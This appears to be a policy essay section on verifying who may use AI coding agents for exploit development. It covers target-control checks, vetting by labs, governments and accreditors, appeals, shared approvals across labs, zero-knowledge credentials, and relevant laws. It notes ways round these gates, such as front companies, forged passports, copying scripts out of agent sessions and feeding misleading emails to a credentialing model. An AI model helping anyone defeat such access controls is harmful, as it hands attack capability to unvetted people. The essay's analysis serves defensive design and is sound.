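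Proof that a user controls a system is a poor test for exploit development. An attacker can install a popular web server on his own laptop, prove he controls it, and use the exploit on other people's servers. If he has already broken into a hospital's website, he can put the verification code there too. But honest bug hunters work on systems they don't control. A researcher testing a payment app could pass only if its maker confirmed her permission, perhaps by publishing its bounty rules in a form the AI company's software could check.

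Enforcement is also incomplete because the agent often runs on the customer's own machine. A tester can copy a script out of the session and run it by hand against any address.

Writing an exploit should require a check on the person, and running one against a live system should also require a check on the target. For example, a tester at a freight company might believe a server belongs to her employer when it belongs to a payroll supplier. Her personal approval would let her write the exploit, but she would fail the target check because she couldn't place the verification code on the supplier's server, and the agent would stop before attacking.

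### Who should do the vetting?

There is a good case for letting the labs decide who gets access. They know what their models can do, they see what users do after approval, and they can decide quickly. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier in two days, which few public bodies could match.

Developers also have their own interests. Kembery and Reed point out that a company may prefer a looser access policy because it brings in more paying customers. It may also prefer a stricter one for its rivals. Anthropic sells Claude Security, so a firm with its own code scanner has to ask a competitor for access to Mythos. To address this problem, the differential access design would have a third party take over when the applicant competes with the developer.

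Governments can identify some front companies that nobody else can. An intelligence agency may have spent years following one that has genuine papers, real staff and a plausible website. That justifies a government check for the most dangerous tier, but it is a weaker reason for a government to approve ordinary testers. A Norwegian power company also has good grounds to object if officials in Washington decide whether it may test its own grid.

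Toh and Jain favour independent bodies, with national AI safety institutes certifying tiers and an international organisation publishing the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the rules that let computers exchange data. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale. It accepts accreditation from CREST, the British government's CHECK scheme for testing firms, or the US programme that accredits assessors of cloud services as evidence for Red Team Access. The accreditor judges whether the firm is competent, and Anthropic decides whether to admit it.

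An accreditor has weaknesses too. It may look at a firm once a year and never see its prompts. If firms pay for their own accreditation and can choose between several bodies, a dishonest firm will look for the most lenient one, as buyers of shell companies do. The best arrangement is probably for outside bodies to certify competence, labs to monitor conduct, and governments to review only the few applicants for the highest tier.

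Outside bodies would be especially useful for appeals. Anthropic's own staff review appeals from users who think they were wrongly banned, and applicants refused by its security programme can only reapply. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user quotes OpenAI as saying that its programme did not support retries or appeals. According to OpenAI's current help page, users can try again when the verification software offers another attempt.

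Scanning the same passport again helps if the first scan was blurry, but not if OpenAI has misjudged the researcher. OpenAI has a reasonable motive for keeping its reasons from applicants, since a full explanation would teach attackers what to change. An outside reviewer could read the reasons in confidence and order a new decision.

### One approval for several labs

Several labs could accept the same approval, so that security firms don't have to apply to each lab separately. The security firm Escape announced on consecutive days that it had joined OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's, after separate approvals. A large company can easily fill in two forms, but a shared approval would save time for a six-person testing firm and let it switch models if one lab raised its prices or lost access to a market. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a small number of providers,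 and a shared approval would make them less dependent.

Sharing also changes an attacker's chances. Suppose two labs each catch 90% of false applications, and their checks fail independently. An attacker who applies to both has a 19% chance of getting into at least one and a 1% chance of getting into both:

1 − 0.9² = 19%

0.1² = 1%

If an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each of two labs' independent checks, he has a 19% chance of getting into at least one lab. If both labs rely on a single check of the same quality, that chance falls to 10%, though passing it gets him into both. One strong model is usually enough for an attack, so the shared check nearly halves his chance of success. The improvement is smaller if the same forged passport would have fooled both labs anyway, and it can disappear if several bodies issue the shared approval and he can try each in turn.

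The main objection to a shared system is that mistakes would spread. Today, if one lab bans a tester by mistake, she can still use the other lab's model. Under a shared system, she might lose access to both at once, and a thief who stole her approval would gain access to both. Labs also disagree about which work is safe, and competition law may limit how closely rivals can cooperate in deciding whom to serve.

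Labs could avoid much of this with a more modest version in which they accept the same evidence, such as an accreditation or proof of control over a server, but make separate decisions. They could also warn one another when someone steals an approved account. Hurel and colleagues suggest the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist content, as a model for sharing information about security incidents.

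### Proving a fact without showing a passport

To give a bug hunter access, a lab may need to know only that a trusted body has checked her identity, that she has a testing certificate, and that nobody has banned her. A zero-knowledge proof can establish facts like these without revealing her name or anything else.

The body would check her passport and certificate once and give her a signed digital credential. When she applies to a lab, her device would use the credential to compute a proof that she has a valid one, and the lab would check the proof without seeing the credential. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists the three properties that make this work. Completeness means she can convince an honest lab if she has a valid credential. Soundness means nobody can do so without one. Zero-knowledge means the lab learns only that she has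 a valid credential.

Anonymity makes bans harder to enforce, since a banned user could return as another anonymous expert. The usual technical answer is a credential that always shows the same lab the same pseudonym for a user. Anthropic could then ban the pseudonym without knowing the user's name. OpenAI would see a different pseudonym, so the two labs couldn't combine their records.

Investigators may need a tester's name after a serious attack, so a gate could keep the name private but let them obtain it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents that do business. Each agent would present a credential that identifies a registered company, and the person behind it would stay hidden from trading partners unless investigators required the name. For human testers, the protection would depend on who can order disclosure. A researcher who reports flaws in her own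 government's surveillance software would gain little if that government could get her name just by asking.

Some relevant facts, such as professional experience, aren't on any official document. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) have a language model read a person's authenticated data, such as emails, financial records or code, and issue a credential that gives a conclusion without revealing the data. A tester might use years of work email to prove that she has a security job. But applicants can alter what the model reads, for example by sending themselves misleading emails, and whoever chooses the model can choose one that leaks private details. Breckenridge and colleagues built a working prototype and studied both attacks. They also note that decentralised credential systems have seen little use.

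Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer such an option. Anthropic requires the physical document and refuses digital IDs, including mobile driving licences, although some of those can already confirm a single fact, such as the holder's age, without showing the rest. Persona, which OpenAI also uses, holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Someone who broke into Anthropic's systems therefore wouldn't find the images there, but they could still be stolen from Persona.

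These credentials would not hide a user's prompts, which can be more sensitive than her name. They also can't show what she intends or stop her from lending her device to someone else. But they would remove one of the strongest reasons for researchers who work under a pseudonym not to apply. A lab could start by accepting them for its lowest tier, where a mistake would do the least damage.

### Does any law require AI companies to verify users?

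No general law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require AI companies to identify users before they can use a coding agent. Toh and Jain point out that the main American and European rules on powerful models set requirements for developers as capability rises but barely address who may have that capability. Their American example, President Biden's order on AI, is no longer in force.

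The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company could use identity checks to help meet that duty, but the Act doesn't require them. Britain's Online Safety Act requires strong age checks for pornography, including AI-generated pornography, but these don't establish a visitor's name.

American sanctions and export controls forbid companies from serving certain people and places, so AI companies have to screen their customers in some way. This requirement is narrower than a bank's duty to identify everyone who opens an account. The June order against Anthropic came closer to such a duty, because Anthropic could obey it only by checking nationality or closing access to the models, but it lasted 18 days. The proposed cloud rule would have covered rented computers. Anthropic says its identity checks help it "comply with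 legal obligations", but doesn't name any.

*How to Count AIs* argues that AI agents that take economically significant actions should have to be registered to a legal entity, and that businesses that deal with them should have to check the registration, as banks check customers. This would help a victim find out who was behind an agent that openly did business with them. It would do little to identify attackers, whose agents would be very unlikely to show a registration.

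China appears to be the exception. Its "deep synthesis" rules, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or national ID number. The rules cover software that generates text, so they would probably apply to a coding agent offered to the Chinese public. But they apply to companies that run a service in China, so they don't require anyone to identify a person abroad who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on a rented computer.
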